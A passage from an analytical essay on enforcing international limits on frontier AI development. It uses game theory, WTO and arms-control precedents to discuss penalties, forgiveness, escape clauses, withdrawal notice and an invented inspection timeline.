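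In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper for the British institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would now accept enforceable terms. The United States has no incentive to restrict its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its models. They think a serious AI crisis might weaken both countries' vetoes, and recommend having treaty texts ready beforehand. A voting rule drafted during a crisis would probably favour whichever government had been hurt.

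A more modest arrangement would let governments decide whether a breach had occurred but have a neutral technical team establish the facts. The team could publish its measurements, such as the number of chips missing from a declared site, without either power's approval. The chemical weapons investigators work in much this way. Their reports could not force anyone to punish Syria, but they gave other governments a common set of facts to vote on. In an AI dispute, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose suppliers are essential to the chip industry, could use such a report to decide whether to join sanctions.

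## How penalties, escape clauses and ways back limit the damage

Once governments accept that someone has broken an AI limit, they must decide how harshly to punish the offender and for how long. A light penalty may encourage another breach, but a heavy one may drive the offender out of the agreement. Drafters can also give governments lawful ways to deal with trouble, such as a temporary exception, a notice period before leaving, or a fixed date when the limits end.

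### How long to punish

In the repeated game, each government threatened to race forever after any breach, but a shorter punishment can also deter cheating. If a breach instead brings one year of open racing, after which both sides return to restraint, the government that cheats gains 0.7 in the year of the breach (3.2 − 2.5) and loses 1.5 in the next (2.5 − 1.0). At a discount factor of 0.9, that loss is worth 1.35, which is more than the gain, so cheating leaves the government worse off.

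| Length of the race | Loss to each side at a discount factor of 0.9 | Lowest discount factor that deters a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.35 | 0.47 |
| 2 years | 2.57 | 0.35 |
| 5 years | 5.53 | 0.32 |
| Forever | 13.50 | 0.32 |

A government that punishes another loses as much as the government it punishes, even if it acted on a false alarm. Longer punishments are worth this loss mainly when monitors miss many breaches. If monitors catch one breach in three, a year of racing is too short to deter a breach, because a one-in-three chance of losing 1.35 is an expected loss of only 0.45, but two years would be enough.

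### Forgiving some breaches

Under *generous tit-for-tat*, a government usually answers a breach in kind but sometimes forgives it. It can forgive with a probability *g* up to

*g* = min{1 − (T − C)/(C − S), (C − R)/(T − R)}.

With the illustrative payoffs, the two terms are 0.63 and 0.68, so a victim can forgive cheating at most 63 per cent of the time. The lower term comes from a rival that cheats once. The rival gains 0.7 by cheating and loses 1.9 if the victim retaliates while the rival holds back again, so the victim must retaliate at least 37 per cent of the time. The higher term comes from a rival that cheats constantly, which would average more than 2.5 if the victim forgave it more than 68 per cent of the time.

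Forgiveness can end the alternating punishment that a mistake sets off under plain tit-for-tat. If each government forgives with probability 0.63 and neither makes a new mistake, the dispute ends within three periods 95 per cent of the time.

The formula assumes that governments see every breach, value the future as much as the present and expect the game to continue. If they value the future less, with a discount factor of 0.9, the limit falls to about 0.59. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found that in games where players take turns, forgiveness is essential when players make mistakes. But exploiters could take advantage of it if cooperation was worth too little or if they already dominated the population.

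Forgiveness also has to be unpredictable. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a related plan, tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two breaches in a row. A rival that knew this could cheat every other year and average 2.85, more than it would get from restraint.

The formula also assumes that no breach is decisive. Suppose a rival never stops advancing, and each period in which it advances alone gives it a 20 per cent chance of a decisive lead. If the victim retaliates in every period after the first, the total risk stays at 20 per cent. If it forgives 63 per cent of the time, the risk reaches 47 per cent after four periods. A government facing a dangerous AI breach should therefore forgive only after inspectors confirm that the work has stopped.

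### Graduated sanctions

Communities that share water, pasture or forest often punish a first offence lightly and repeated offences more severely. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom called these penalties *graduated sanctions*, and in 1990 she listed them among eight features of long-lasting local arrangements. In some Japanese villages, guards on common land could demand cash and saké from people they caught breaking the rules, and the village could shun or banish a persistent offender. Ostrom thought light penalties worked partly by reassuring everyone else that monitors were catching offenders.

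Her cases involved between 50 and 15,000 people. They could watch one another, a single offence did little harm, and offenders usually had to go on living beside their neighbours. Rival states meet few of these conditions. Graduated sanctions did not bring Syria back into compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, or Russia with New START. These two cases suggest that mild penalties have little effect on a government that cares more about a war than about its standing, though they can't show that graduated sanctions always fail between states.

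A first penalty of 0.3 would also leave a cheat with a net gain of 0.4 on a breach worth 0.7. Governments could still use light penalties for AI breaches that cannot be decisive, such as a late declaration or a few missing chips. A training run far above the cap would need a strong response the first time. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted lists penalties of increasing severity but doesn't match them to particular breaches.

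### Retaliation set by an arbitrator

The World Trade Organization limits how far an injured government can retaliate. If a country loses a dispute and keeps its unlawful policy, the winner may ask to suspend trade concessions. When the two disagree about the amount, an arbitrator sets it equivalent to the continuing harm. This removes one cause of escalation, because neither side has to accept the other's estimate.

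In 2007 arbitrators assessed the harm from American restrictions that had shut Antigua and Barbuda's online betting companies out of the US market. Antigua claimed $3.4 billion a year, the United States estimated $500,000, and the arbitrators allowed $21 million a year. Taxing American imports would have hurt Antigua itself, so the arbitrators let it suspend protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property instead. More than ten years later, Antigua was still pressing the United States for a settlement.

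Critics conclude that the system favours large economies, whose retaliation can hurt. The European Union had more success than Antigua when it challenged American steel tariffs. President George W. Bush imposed them in March 2002 and lifted them in December 2003, after the WTO ruled against them and the EU threatened duties on about $2.2 billion of American goods. In an AI agreement, the United States and China could hurt each other this way, but a smaller member would be closer to Antigua's position.

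WTO retaliation normally covers only harm that continues after the deadline for compliance, so the United States faced no penalty for about 20 months of tariffs in the steel dispute. This weakness would matter more in AI, because a government could finish a forbidden training run in less time. Arbitrators would also struggle to value the harm, because a strategic lead has no market price. They could more easily set compensation for a slower breach, such as the diversion of chips from a declared site.

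### Paying for an exception

Bush had justified the steel tariffs under an *escape clause*, which lets a government temporarily suspend a promise without leaving an agreement. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) argue that such clauses make cooperation more durable when governments can't predict pressure at home. In their model, two governments first agree on a penalty for using the clause. In each later period, an unexpected shock may increase the demand for protection. A government under heavy pressure can protect an industry, accept the penalty and return to cooperation in the next period. An institution verifies that the government has accepted the penalty but does not have to force it to do so.

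The penalty for using an escape clause must be high enough to discourage routine use but low enough that a government in a crisis would rather use the clause than leave. With the illustrative payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, a government that breaks the AI agreement for good loses 13.5 in later years. That far exceeds the usual gain of 0.7, but if a crisis raised the gain to 15, the government would leave. If it could take a one-year exception for a penalty of 5, it would do better to use the clause and stay. A penalty below 0.7 would tempt it to use the clause every year, while one above 13.5 would make leaving the better choice.

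The history of world trade rules gives the theory some support. Governments used the main escape clause, which exposed them to demands for compensation or retaliation, only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used anti-dumping duties, which had milder consequences for them, more than 2,000 times after 1970. The comparison isn't exact, because anti-dumping duties are meant for goods sold at unfairly low prices, but Rosendorff and Milner treat the two as substitutes.

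A government might also exaggerate its difficulties to use an escape clause. After an exception ends, the WTO generally bars the government from protecting the same product again for at least as long as the exception lasted. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) studies escape clauses when each government knows its own political pressures better than others do. A waiting period discourages false claims because a government that uses its exception now may not have one when it needs it.

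The main objection to escape clauses is that a short exception might be all an AI project needs. A one-year exception would outlast a seven-month response window, and a government that had gained a decisive lead would have no reason to accept a penalty or return to compliance. The ABM and INF treaties allowed withdrawal but not temporary breaches. Rosendorff and Milner think leaders face fewer sudden demands at home over arms control than over trade. Arms negotiators may also have feared the lasting effects of a short exception. AI combines domestic pressure with the risk of lasting effects, because companies and investors would press for exceptions that rivals could not safely grant.

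An AI treaty could still allow exceptions that cannot produce a breakout. For example, a government might run extra chips during a medical emergency, with inspectors present, if it first switched off an equal number elsewhere.

### Notice, consultation, review and expiry

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed major arms and environmental treaties and found none that specified what must be achieved before the whole treaty could end. Most of the treaties' exit terms concern governments that want to leave early. The table compares four provisions that an AI agreement might use.

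| Provision | Breach it helps with | How a government could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| **Withdrawal notice** | Sudden open withdrawal | Prepare a race during the notice period, or threaten to leave to win concessions |
| **Consultation commission** | Reinterpretation, and accidents that look deliberate | Keep talking while a secret project advances |
| **Scheduled review** | Evasion through outdated definitions and limits | Block an update until others make concessions |
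| **Automatic expiry** | Withdrawal or cheating by a government that could wait for a lawful end | Stockpile chips for the end date, or refuse to renew |

Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, about the time it took to build the fastest-built frontier data centre. This is meant to let members respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. Scher and colleagues propose 12 months, during which the departing country must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The longer period protects the remaining members from the departing country, but a member worried about an outsider might not be able to wait a year.

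North Korea showed how a government can exploit a notice period. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, then suspended its withdrawal a day before the period ended. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that one more day was enough. Under an AI treaty, the full notice period should restart whenever a government revives a suspended notice, and inspections should continue until that period ends.

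Consultation has helped governments deal with ambiguous acts, but it needs deadlines. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar went six years without an answer, which would be too long for an AI dispute.

Scher and colleagues propose reviews every three years, which may also be too late. In Gan's main example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, or after 10.9 months if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six. Members would need a review within the first year, and perhaps a rule that automatically tightens some limits unless they agree otherwise.

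Automatic expiry makes sense if a short pause brings most of the benefit. In Gan's simulation, a 12-month joint pause reduces the risk of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 27 per cent, and a 24-month pause to 7 per cent. These figures apply if the danger ends when the first country completes its AI programme. If both countries' programmes remain dangerous until completion, the risk after a 24-month pause is still 79 per cent. Governments would have to know which assumption was right before choosing a safe end date.

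Finke proposes a limit lasting five years, during which a new organisation would draft the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. But a government that wanted to race could refuse both the conditions and the extension. Drafters could prevent this by keeping the limit in force during a short further negotiation, though governments would be less willing to sign a limit that no single member could end.

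### From an alarm to restored compliance

In Gan's model, if two countries, A and B, have paused frontier development for 18 months, a secret programme in B would need 7.1 months to catch up with A. The agreement needs a response window of at least 6.89 months, which leaves about six days between a finding and an effective response. A could hardly restart development that quickly, but inspectors could switch off the suspected computers.

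In this invented case, a company in B begins a banned training run at a declared data centre, and power meters raise an alarm 90 days later. The deadlines for acknowledgement, explanation and access come from Scher and colleagues. The last column shows how much longer the programme would need if it had continued elsewhere.

| Time after the alarm | What happens | Days left |
|---|---|---|
| **Day 0** | A privately notifies B and the inspectorate. | 126 |
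| **36 hours** | B acknowledges the complaint and preserves the site's records. | 124 |
| **Day 5** | B says the chips are only answering users' requests. A is not convinced. | 121 |
| **Day 6** | Inspectors enter and switch off the suspected computers. | 120 |
| **Day 30** | Company records and an employee's testimony confirm the breach. | 96 |
| **Day 45** | The company deletes the model under supervision. B closes the site, surrenders some chips and pays for more inspections. | 81 |
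| **Day 120** | Inspectors find no continuing breach. The site reopens, and closer checks continue for a year. | 6 |

The shutdown on day 6 matters most. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets a technical body order chips to be shut off when it cannot verify their use, but either leading power could veto the order unless drafters added reverse voting. Inspectors would also need physical control of the power supply in case B refused to cooperate. If the inspectors could not stop B's work, A would have to begin restarting its own development on day 6.

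If the alarm were false, A should compensate B for the lost computing time. If it were true, stopping the run would not be enough to deter a breach, because B would have risked nothing by trying. At the lowest level of monitoring in Gan's model, B's total loss from the closed site, lost chips and other penalties would have to be about 1.5, the same as its loss from a return to racing. B would still have a reason to cooperate, because it would recover its normal rights after day 120.

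This timetable depends on early detection. At the level of monitoring the model requires in month 18, inspectors would have only about a 15 per cent chance of finding the run within 90 days. Even if they watched the company delete its model, they could not prove that nobody had kept a copy.
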